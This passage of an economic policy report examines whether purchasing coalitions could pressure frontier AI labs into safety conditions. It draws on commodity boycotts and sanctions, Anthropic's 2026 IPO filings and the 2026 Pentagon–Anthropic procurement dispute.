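The Soy Moratorium lasted almost twenty years and ended because its members came under pressure, not because other buyers replaced them. Soy farmers had long complained that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in much of the Amazon clear up to 20% of their forest. Mato Grosso and other large soy-growing states passed laws that denied tax incentives to companies with policies stricter than Brazilian law required. Mato Grosso's tax change took effect on 1 January 2026, and the main trade association and many of its members left the moratorium that month. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*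 describes the tax change as a key factor in their departure. By July, the moratorium's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

On 12 August, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising its members were constitutional. The trade association said the ruling was unlikely to revive the agreement (Associated Press, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). Brazil's competition authority, which had been investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel, closed the case after the ruling (MLex, *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026), but by then the moratorium had no members left.

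The compliance threshold leaves out this danger because it considers only a producer's gains and losses. Members also have to find it worthwhile to stay. A coalition with 90% of the market had far more buying power than it needed to influence soy farmers, but a tax change broke it up. AI buyers could face similar penalties if a government objected to their conditions, and companies that jointly refuse to buy from a particular lab could face similar accusations of running a cartel.

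Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the moratorium will lead to an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. They doubt that promises by individual companies could replace the moratorium. If some companies abandoned their promises, the market could split, with soy from old farmland going to the remaining committed buyers and soy from newly cleared land going to everyone else.

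### Palm oil

The palm oil market already resembles this split. In December 2013, Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, promised to stop buying from suppliers that cleared forest or drained peatland. Other companies followed, and refiners with such policies now control most of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, the two main producers. Refiners are well placed to impose conditions because thousands of plantations sell through a much smaller number of them.

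A producer that these refiners drop can sell to a refiner without a policy. That refiner may supply customers in India, China or Indonesia's own biofuel industry, many of whom do not ask about deforestation. If refiners with a policy handled 80% of all palm oil, the others could still take every tonne from newly cleared land as long as it made up less than 20% of the total. They wouldn't need spare capacity, because the compliant oil they used to buy could go to the refiners with a policy.

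Deforestation for palm oil in Indonesia fell during the 2010s. But palm oil prices were also falling for much of that time, which made new plantations less attractive, and the Indonesian government restricted new permits. The pledges are harder to evaluate than the Soy Moratorium, which covered the Amazon but not the Cerrado. Companies usually applied their palm oil pledges to all their suppliers, so researchers have no obvious group of unaffected plantations to use as a comparison.

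### Russian oil

Russia replaced nearly all the oil sales volume it lost, but it still lost money. Europe bought roughly half of Russia's crude oil exports before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On 5 December 2022, the European Union banned imports of Russian crude by sea. *Holding its ground* (Voloshin, 2026) recounts that Poland and Germany stopped buying it by pipeline in 2023 and the Czech Republic in 2025, while Hungary and Slovakia still receive it.

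The EU, the G7 countries and Australia also set a price cap, which let their companies ship or insure Russian crude for buyers elsewhere only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. These governments wanted Russian oil to keep reaching other buyers, because losing it would have raised prices for everyone. They accepted a high volume leakage rate and tried to lower what Russia earned from each barrel.

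Russia sent most of the oil to Asia. China and India are now its largest buyers, according to MarineLink's *Strong Demand in India Flips Russian Urals to Premium* (2026). The cap was less effective than its designers had hoped because it applied only to cargoes that used Western services, and Russia acquired a "shadow fleet" of tankers that could operate without them. Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026) reports that Urals, Russia's main export grade, averaged about $72 a barrel in 2026, well above the original cap.

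#### What the diversion cost

The size of the discount on Russian oil depends on where it is measured. In early November 2026, Urals cost $31 to $33 less per barrel than Brent, the international benchmark, at Russia's western ports, but only $2.25 less when delivered to India's west coast. The gap at the ports was the widest since April 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026), yet export volumes held steady.

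Indian refiners therefore received less than half of the port discount. Much of the rest paid for transport. Voloshin put the cost of shipping Urals through the Suez Canal to China at about $20 a barrel in September, and to India at about $2 less. The remainder covered insurance and other costs, or went to the traders in between. If some of these traders or shipowners are Russian, part of the money returns to Russia.

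In a simplified example, Russia sells 100 barrels at $95 each, half of them to Europe. Europe then stops buying, and other buyers take all its barrels, but the price at Russian ports falls to $65. Counting only Russia's own sales, *L* is 100%. Revenue falls by $3,000, from $9,500 to $6,500. That loss is 63% of the $4,750 that Europe used to pay, so *r* is 0.37. If the existing customers had kept paying $95, *r* would have been 0.68. If everyone had received a discount of only $10, *r* would have been 0.79.

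These figures probably overstate the effect of the embargo in late 2026 because they attribute the whole discount to it, although conflict in the Middle East had raised shipping costs and demand was weak. World prices also sometimes matter more than the discount. Charter'97 attributes the 30% fall in the price of Urals in November mainly to a fall in Brent. Comparing Russia's revenue before and after the embargo would therefore be a poor measure of what the coalition achieved.

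The discount also changed with the alternatives available to other buyers. In August 2026, tensions around Iran disrupted oil shipments from the Persian Gulf, and Indian and Chinese refiners bid up the price of Russian oil. MarineLink reports that sellers were asking up to $1 a barrel above Brent for Urals delivered to India. When Gulf supplies recovered, India bought more of its oil there and the discount returned.

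Rival labs have the same role as the Gulf producers when a lab loses a coalition's business. The lab has to offer outside buyers a good price if they can easily get a similar model elsewhere, but it may not need to offer a discount at all if its rivals have no spare capacity. A coalition is therefore in a stronger position when compliant labs have enough capacity to supply outside buyers as well as its own members.

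Europe was the natural market for Urals crude, and European refineries had been built to process it. When Russia sold to India instead, it had to pay for a tanker voyage of several weeks. Distance adds very little to a lab's costs, so a lab would probably keep more of what outside buyers pay than Russia did.

The financial loss did not get Russia to do what the coalition wanted. The war was still going on in August 2026, more than three and a half years after the embargo began, with drone strikes continuing on Russia's export terminals. The embargo may have limited what Russia could spend on the war, but withdrawing from Ukraine would have been an enormous concession for its government, so *C* in the compliance threshold was too high for the lost revenue to outweigh.

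### Comparing the cases

The table measures volume leakage for the sellers that the coalition avoided. If one of these sellers replaced its lost sales by swapping customers with a compliant seller, the replacement sales count as leakage, even if total demand did not change.

| Market | Coalition's share | Could sellers meet the condition for the coalition alone? | Volume leakage | Change in producers' conduct |
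|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in California | One state in a regional market | Yes, by choosing which plants supplied it | Up to 100% in a calculation | Little expected from the carbon market alone |
| Amazon soy | About 90% of purchases | Not within a single farm | None found nearby, some possible further away | 35% less deforestation on soy-suitable land |
| Amazon beef | About half of cattle under monitoring | Yes, by moving cattle between ranches | Evidence of leakage, but no reliable rate | Less clearing by direct suppliers, no average effect on surrounding forest |
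| Palm oil | Most refining capacity | Often, by selling to two groups of refiners | Unknown | Uncertain |
| Russian crude oil | Roughly half of Russia's exports | No | Close to 100% | Russia continued the war |

The soy traders, with about 90% of the market, had the largest known share of any coalition and were the only one with a clear effect on producers. The table doesn't show that a coalition of AI buyers would need a similar share, because soy farmers also had plenty of old farmland to use and the government's satellites made violations easy to find. The traders might have succeeded with half the market and the same advantages, or failed with 90% if there had been no monitoring.

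Soy and beef are the closest comparison, since both agreements covered the same region in roughly the same period. But besides the difference in market share, cattle are harder to trace than soy, because a calf may live on several ranches before slaughter. The researchers also measured different things, so the 35% for soy and the zero for beef can't be compared directly.

The selection of cases is also a problem, because they are well known partly for their large buyers or striking outcomes. Researchers with satellite data are unlikely to have studied a boycott that failed quietly after six months. In California and in the Russian embargo, governments compelled the buyers to take part, so neither case shows how long a voluntary coalition would have held together. None of the sellers resembled a frontier AI lab, which has few competitors and makes most of its important safety decisions for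 all its customers at once.

The end of the Soy Moratorium could provide better evidence. The coalition's share fell from about 90% to nothing within months, while the satellites, the property register and the supply of old farmland remained. If farmers in the Amazon start clearing forest for soy again and farmers in the Cerrado do not clear land faster, that will strongly suggest that the traders' buying power had been limiting clearing in the Amazon.

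## AI market data: who could replace the coalition's spending

How much revenue a lab would recover after a coalition left depends on who its other customers are and what its computing costs. The fullest public record of both is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and an amendment it filed in November. No safety coalition has left Anthropic, so these documents can't give a value for *r*, but they help narrow its range.

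### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic earned about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Around 80% came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Many of their contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a coalition could withdraw quickly. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than the company earned in the previous three months.

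Anthropic is offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. A bank that accepts the discount would have to keep paying Anthropic during a boycott, so a coalition should try to recruit members before they sign.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue between January and September, though none provided more than 10%, as McEachran (2026) notes in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In 2025, two customers provided 12% each.

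A coalition without any of these very large customers would need many members. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. At that average, a coalition would need about 1,600 members to reach 10% of Anthropic's revenue. It would probably need more than 2,000 without the five largest customers, which raise the average. The GovAI Coalition has members from 600 agencies, most of which presumably spend far less than $2.2 million on any one lab.

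Organisers would do better to start with the biggest spenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts about 250 customers that spend more than $10 million a year.

Anthropic makes 48% of its sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon can often move to another lab's model without finding a new supplier, which makes joining a coalition easier. But Amazon's other customers can switch to Claude just as easily, and their spending could replace the hospital's.

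### Computing bills that stay the same when sales fall

By October, Anthropic had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if its customers use little of it. Including chip leases, the total was as much as $750 billion. The November amendment raised it to $895.4 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

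About half of that sum falls due before 2031, and $69.8 billion within a year of September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments relates to contracts that allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met.

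If a coalition that provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue had left just before the third quarter, the company would have lost $1.7 billion in revenue that quarter. If it had replaced none of this and cut no costs, its operating loss would have been $2.3 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

The same commitments also give Anthropic a strong reason to find other buyers. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or about 15 cents for every dollar they paid. It could sell the freed capacity at half price and still take in more than three times what that capacity costs. If it offered the discount only to new customers and filled all the freed capacity, *L* would be 100% and *r* would be 0.5.

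### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic, but its executives and reports of an investor call provide some comparable figures. The table's OpenAI figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, and its Anthropic figures come from Sacra.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
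| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Sources of revenue | 79% usage fees, 21% subscriptions (January to September) | Half enterprise, half consumer |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its cloud partners' sales of Claude as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales.

Google and xAI do not appear to publish a breakdown of their AI customers. A coalition's share of revenue would also matter less at Google, because it can pay for AI development out of its advertising profits. Losing a quarter of Gemini's business customers would hurt the managers responsible for those sales but would barely affect the parent company's ability to train the next model.

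inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract under which SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. A lab that loses a coalition's business could similarly rent its spare chips to a rival instead of looking for new customers for its own models.

The coalition might pay some of that rent itself. If its members left xAI for Anthropic, and Anthropic rented more of SpaceX's chips to serve them, part of their money would return to the company they had left. Google would also get back part of the money from members who left it for Anthropic, because it sells Anthropic computing and resells its models. At serving costs of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the returned share would be fairly small unless the members bought Claude through Google's cloud.

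### How much each group could replace

A coalition that accounts for 10% of Anthropic's revenue would currently spend about $1.7 billion a quarter. Whether outside buyers could replace that spending depends on how much they already buy and how much more they could use.

#### Defence agencies

Anthropic's published figures do not separate defence revenue. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million in a single year, that would be 0.3% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Replacing the coalition's spending would take 34 such payments a year.

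Defence spending on AI may have grown a lot since then, but it would have to grow enormously to replace a large commercial coalition's spending. Defence agencies probably matter more for *D* than for *r*, because they can penalise a lab for restraint, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

#### Foreign buyers and middle powers

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, foreign customers spent about $5.7 billion and would have to spend 30% more to replace a coalition of American companies. That is a large increase, but Anthropic's total revenue grew 47% that quarter.

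Foreign governments could also join a coalition. The argument for joint procurement by middle powers is that each is too small to negotiate with a frontier lab alone, but together they represent a market no lab would want to lose. They could also share the cost of testing models, and a single contract would prevent a lab from offering one government better terms for dropping its conditions.

Sceptics can reply that most of the foreign revenue comes from private companies, whose purchases governments don't control. Suppose that half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, or 17% of its total revenue, comes from countries that join the coalition, and that public bodies make a tenth of the purchases there. The governments would then control less than 2% of the lab's revenue. To use the full 17%, they would have to go beyond procurement and regulate private companies by forbidding them to buy from the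 lab.

Middle powers may also need the labs more than the labs need them. A ministry that gives up the best models may have no domestic alternative as good, and its country's companies would object if foreign rivals kept using those models. The US government could retaliate on a lab's behalf.

The disagreement partly depends on what the governments ask for. At the third-quarter pace, 1.7% of Anthropic's revenue is more than $1.1 billion a year. If the lab could replace half of that, refusing would still lose it almost $600 million a year. That loss would easily be enough to make it accept the $30 million testing programme in the earlier example, but not nearly enough to make it stop training more capable models.

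#### Consumers

Anthropic would need 28 million new subscribers at $20 a month to replace $1.7 billion a quarter. That would add about 70% to the roughly 40 million customers it has who spend less than $100,000 a year. A forecast by the research firm Emarketer, reported in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, suggests that this would be difficult. The firm expects 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

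OpenAI is in a better position to replace a coalition's spending. Its consumer business earns about $5 billion a quarter from roughly 100 million subscribers, or about $50 each, so it would need 20 million more subscribers to replace 10% of its total revenue. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter, though it would presumably have gained most of them whether or not a coalition had left.

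OpenAI could also offer more generous limits to the free users who make up most of its 1.2 billion weekly users. These users could quickly fill any spare capacity, but by the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising was earning only about $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per free user. Volume leakage could therefore reach 100% while *r* stayed close to zero.

#### Less demanding enterprises

Other businesses are the most plausible replacement for the coalition's spending. If usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, as they did over the first nine months, they came to $13.4 billion. If the coalition accounted for $1.7 billion of that, the remaining customers would have to spend about 15% more to replace it. They already have contracts and working software, so some could do this by giving Claude more work.

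Businesses that do not ask how a lab tests its models may also be careless about how they use those models. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7% of its revenue between January and September, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company warned investors that restricting such customers more tightly could slow its growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports.

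This estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, so it doesn't show how much of the revenue came from dangerous use. But it suggests that leakage could do additional harm, because a lab that has lost a coalition of banks and hospitals could recover some of the money by enforcing its rules less strictly. The coalition would then have worsened one part of the lab's conduct while trying to improve another.

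### How readily customers switch

The elasticity estimates given earlier suggest that a general price cut would recover little revenue, but they are uncertain. Demirer and colleagues obtained their preferred elasticity of 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. Software developers can switch between these hosts with almost no effort, so total demand for AI probably responds less to price than this estimate implies.

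The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. In the earlier example, where a coalition buys 20% of output from labs with fixed capacity, this range implies an *r* between about −0.4 and 0.3 if the labs refill their capacity with a general price cut.

Individual labs can do better by winning customers from each other, but evidence from early 2025 suggests that price cuts alone would not win them many. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched to it from the previous Claude model, and use of rival models did not visibly fall. *Demand for LLMs* also notes that Claude stayed popular on the marketplace OpenRouter even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and did better on a coding test.

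Most companies that use several models seem only to be experimenting with the extra ones. In mid-2025, about half of Microsoft's cloud customers used a single model, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model.

Better models attract more customers. Anthropic's share of use on OpenRouter reached 50% in early 2025, but Google overtook it and had just over 40% by the middle of the year. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February. OpenRouter's users do an unusual amount of programming and role-play, so a hospital would probably change models less often than they do.

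In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to payment data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Its growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's accelerated. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models becoming less impressive relative to its rivals'.

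A coalition could take advantage of this by acting when a lab's models have fallen behind and it is already struggling to keep its customers. A lab with the best model on the market can probably replace lost customers without much of a discount. But members will also find it easier to leave a lab that has fallen behind, so the lab may not be able to tell whether they left because of its safety practices or its products.

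Labs also rarely cut the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in only 0.9% of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open ones. Labs instead release cheaper models. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched its earlier GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task. If a lab brought such a release forward to refill its capacity, outsiders would not know why.

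### Whether capacity is still scarce

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab short of computing power has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity.

The value of *r* depends on how the lab has been handling demand beyond its existing capacity. If it has been delaying new customers, it can give them the capacity the coalition used, and *r* is close to 1. If it has been buying extra capacity to serve everyone, it would have served the new customers anyway, so their spending doesn't replace the coalition's. In that case, the lab can still save money by buying less extra capacity.

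Anthropic clearly bought extra capacity in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, about half of its computing bill, even though these cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, twice the average in the first half of the year, Anthropic would recover 30% of its loss by giving up some of that capacity when the coalition leaves. The compliance threshold would then rise by just over 40%.

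Labs' price cuts suggest that waiting lists were not normal in late 2026, since a company with customers queuing for all its capacity would have little reason to cut prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits "aggressive price cuts" with part of OpenAI's recovery.

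Capacity can still run short at busy times or for the newest models, and labs could be making room for growth they expect. But an *r* of 1 currently looks unlikely for a coalition that provides a large share of revenue.

### Moving the chips to research

A lab that loses customers can also use the freed chips to train its next model. Anthropic already uses most of its computing for purposes other than serving customers. Sacra's figures imply that it spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and serving customers accounted for at most $2.4 billion of that. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but this is more than Sacra's total for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs.)

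If a coalition with 25% of Anthropic's revenue had left at the start of the year, the company would have lost $4.1 billion over six months and freed about $0.6 billion of computing. If it had moved all the freed capacity to research, its computing for research and other uses would have risen 9%, from $6.5 billion to $7.1 billion.

A coalition that wants to slow AI development should take this seriously, because its withdrawal could briefly speed up training. But the $4.1 billion would have paid for almost seven times as much computing as the withdrawal freed, so over a longer period the lab can train less than it otherwise would, unless no more chips are for sale or investors replace the missing money.

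### Investors as a substitute for customers

Investors have funded AI development on a scale that few purchasing coalitions could match. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. If it had lost 10% of its revenue and replaced none of it, its operating loss would have risen from $10.9 billion to $11.9 billion, an increase that investors who accept the current loss might well accept too.

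Anthropic has less need of new funding. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it lost a coalition that provided 25% of its revenue and replaced 80% of that revenue, it would be short by about $3.4 billion a year. These funds could cover the shortfall for decades, but Anthropic also needs them for its computing commitments.

But investors lend and buy shares because they expect revenue to grow. Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation when it went public, about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors kept the same multiple, a lasting 5% fall in revenue would reduce its value by $70 billion. Nobody knows whether they would, and they might overlook a loss they thought was temporary.

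Investors who care more about revenue than profit could help the coalition. They might want a lab to spend $1.2 billion meeting a safety condition rather than lose $1 billion in sales, even though losing the sales would leave it with more profit. For a lab with such investors, the compliance threshold would be lower than the formula suggests. So although investor funding makes it easier for a lab to survive a boycott, it also gives the lab a reason to avoid one.

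### Growth and replacement

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, a lab that lost 10% of its revenue would recover it in about 25 days, and one that lost 25% would recover it in less than ten weeks. Journalists would probably report that the boycott had failed.

That conclusion would be wrong if the new sales would have happened anyway. In the table, a lab earns 100 in one quarter and then loses a coalition that provided 10 of that revenue. If the coalition had stayed, its spending would have grown as fast as everyone else's.

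| What happens | Revenue in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| The coalition stays | 147 |
| It leaves and outside buyers replace nothing | 132 |
| It leaves and they replace half | 140 |
| It leaves and they replace everything | 147 |

Revenue rises by at least 32% in every row, so a rise is almost no evidence about *r*, the revenue replacement rate. That rate depends on the gap between what the lab earned and the 147 it would have earned if the coalition had stayed, and nobody can observe the second figure. Comparing the lab with its rivals would not help, because the rivals may have gained the coalition's business. A sudden discount for new customers or looser usage limits, if either came shortly after the coalition left, would be more useful evidence.

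Because customers' spending is growing, each customer is also worth more than its current bill. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. When a coalition leaves, the lab also loses the future growth in the coalition's spending. If outside buyers fill in only by buying a few months earlier than they otherwise would have, the lab recovers some revenue now but has fewer new customers to win later.

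### What a quarter of the revenue could buy

Suppose a coalition provides 25% of a lab's revenue, the same share that Anthropic gets from its five largest customers, and other buyers would replace 80% of that if the coalition stopped buying. Refusing the coalition's condition would then cost the lab 5% of its revenue (25% × 20%). The lab would therefore accept the condition only if doing so cost at most 5% of its revenue, including any profit lost from buyers who object.

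The table shows how this limit changes with *r* for a lab with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter rate. The figures exclude any costs the lab avoids when its sales fall.

| Revenue replacement rate (*r*) | Highest cost the lab would accept | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% of revenue | $17 billion |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | $8.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 5% | $3.4 billion |
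| 0.95 | 1.25% | $0.85 billion |

An *r* of 0.8 is fairly pessimistic for the coalition, because to reach it the lab would have to sell all the freed capacity at a discount of only 20% and limit that discount to new sales.

Even so, $3.4 billion a year would pay for the $30 million testing programme more than a hundred times over. If a lab with this much revenue refused such a programme, cost would probably not be the reason. The lab might fear what the testers would find, or that they would steal or leak its secrets.

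Removing customers who break the rules is closer to the limit of what this coalition could persuade a lab to do, and may be past it. A lab that lost all the revenue Anthropic attributes to these customers would give up 5 to 7% of its revenue, though it could reduce the loss by selling some of their capacity to other customers.

If a lab's revenue is growing 47% a quarter and that growth falls 12 days behind schedule, the lab earns about 5% less than it otherwise would for as long as that pace continues. The coalition therefore could not make the lab accept a longer setback. Postponing one model by 12 days would usually cost less because the lab's other models would keep selling, but postponing it by several months could cost far more. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter, a seven-week setback would cost the lab the same 5%.

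## The AI purchasing disputes of 2026

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to change its terms or lose the department's business. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI, so its aims were nearly the opposite of those of a coalition that buys only from labs that meet safety conditions. But it used the same form of pressure, making its business depend on a condition. Anthropic refused, and each side then had to replace the other or do without it.

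### A condition that cost almost nothing to meet

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

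In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

The Pentagon's condition was separable, since Anthropic could have met it by rewriting one customer's contract. Complying would also have been inexpensive. The two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude. A lab that considered only the expense would have agreed.

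On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and all other federal agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

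The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) compared it with the company's revenue, which was reportedly expected to be at least $18 billion that year. Spread over two years, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.6% of that revenue. Even if Anthropic could not have replaced any of the money, the compliance threshold implies that it would have complied only if doing so cost less than $100 million a year.

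Anthropic's objection was mostly one of principle. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have feared losing employees who had joined because of its position on safety. So *C* in the compliance threshold has to include whatever a lab's leaders would sacrifice for their principles, which can be far more than the cost of the work. A lab that objected as strongly to outside testing could be just as hard to persuade, even if the tests were cheap.

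### From one contract to every contractor

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Congress had created the designation to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and Kahn reports that the government had never applied it to an American company.

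Hegseth's order was flow-down in its broadest form. A software company that sold one product to the army would have had to stop using Claude in its work for every other customer. Taken literally, the order would also have stopped Amazon and Google from selling computing to Anthropic, since both do business with the military. A lab can try to replace lost customers, but it needs chips to serve the new ones. Kahn noted that Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia might also have had to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

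The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists what Anthropic's executives told the courts the company could lose. Some estimates are for annual recurring revenue, the amount continuing contracts bring in over a year. The last column compares each estimate with the $18 billion Anthropic reportedly expected to earn in 2026.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate | Share of expected revenue |
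|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | At least 0.8% |
| All work for the Pentagon, including through other companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars | At least 1% |
| All expected public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | At least 2.8% |
| Business with anyone who might follow the broadest reading of the order | Multiple billions of dollars | At least 11% |

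The Pentagon made refusal more than ten times as expensive by extending its condition to contractors. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, but it probably doubted that the courts would allow the broadest version. Kahn quotes Peter Harrell, a former White House official, as saying that the Pentagon could not legally tell contractors to avoid Anthropic in their private business. If Anthropic thought the full ban had a one in five chance of surviving, a possible loss of $2 billion had an expected cost of $400 million.

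The estimates come from Anthropic, which was seeking an injunction and had good reason to make its losses sound large. Its executives also described specific deals, which were much smaller. One partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project that Anthropic had expected to lead to more than $100 million in revenue. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions.

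Some of these customers had no obvious reason to care whether Claude could control weapons. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they were associated with it. When calculating the compliance threshold, the cost of refusing should include any revenue lost from these customers as well as from the Pentagon. A coalition of hospitals could not frighten a lab's other customers in this way, though it might persuade some of them that the lab's models were unsafe.

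### What the courts left in place

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

In the California case, the government gave up much of the order's scope before the judge ruled. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under this designation, a contractor could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, Hegseth's order and the government-wide ban. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, restored access to Claude on 3 April.

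On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin called this part of his order a "secondary boycott", a boycott that extends to those who deal with its main target.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

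On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

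As of early December, the Pentagon can apparently still exclude Claude from its own systems. MeriTalk reported in April that the surviving designation also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Contractors can still use the models in work for other customers. Anthropic therefore risks losing roughly the business in the first two rows of the table, not the billions in the last row.

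This is close to the narrow form of flow-down, which lets a contractor reshuffle by running its military work on one lab's models and everything else on Claude. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Microsoft decided within a week of Hegseth's order that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lockheed Martin, which earns much of its money from the military, said it would follow the government's direction and use other labs' models.

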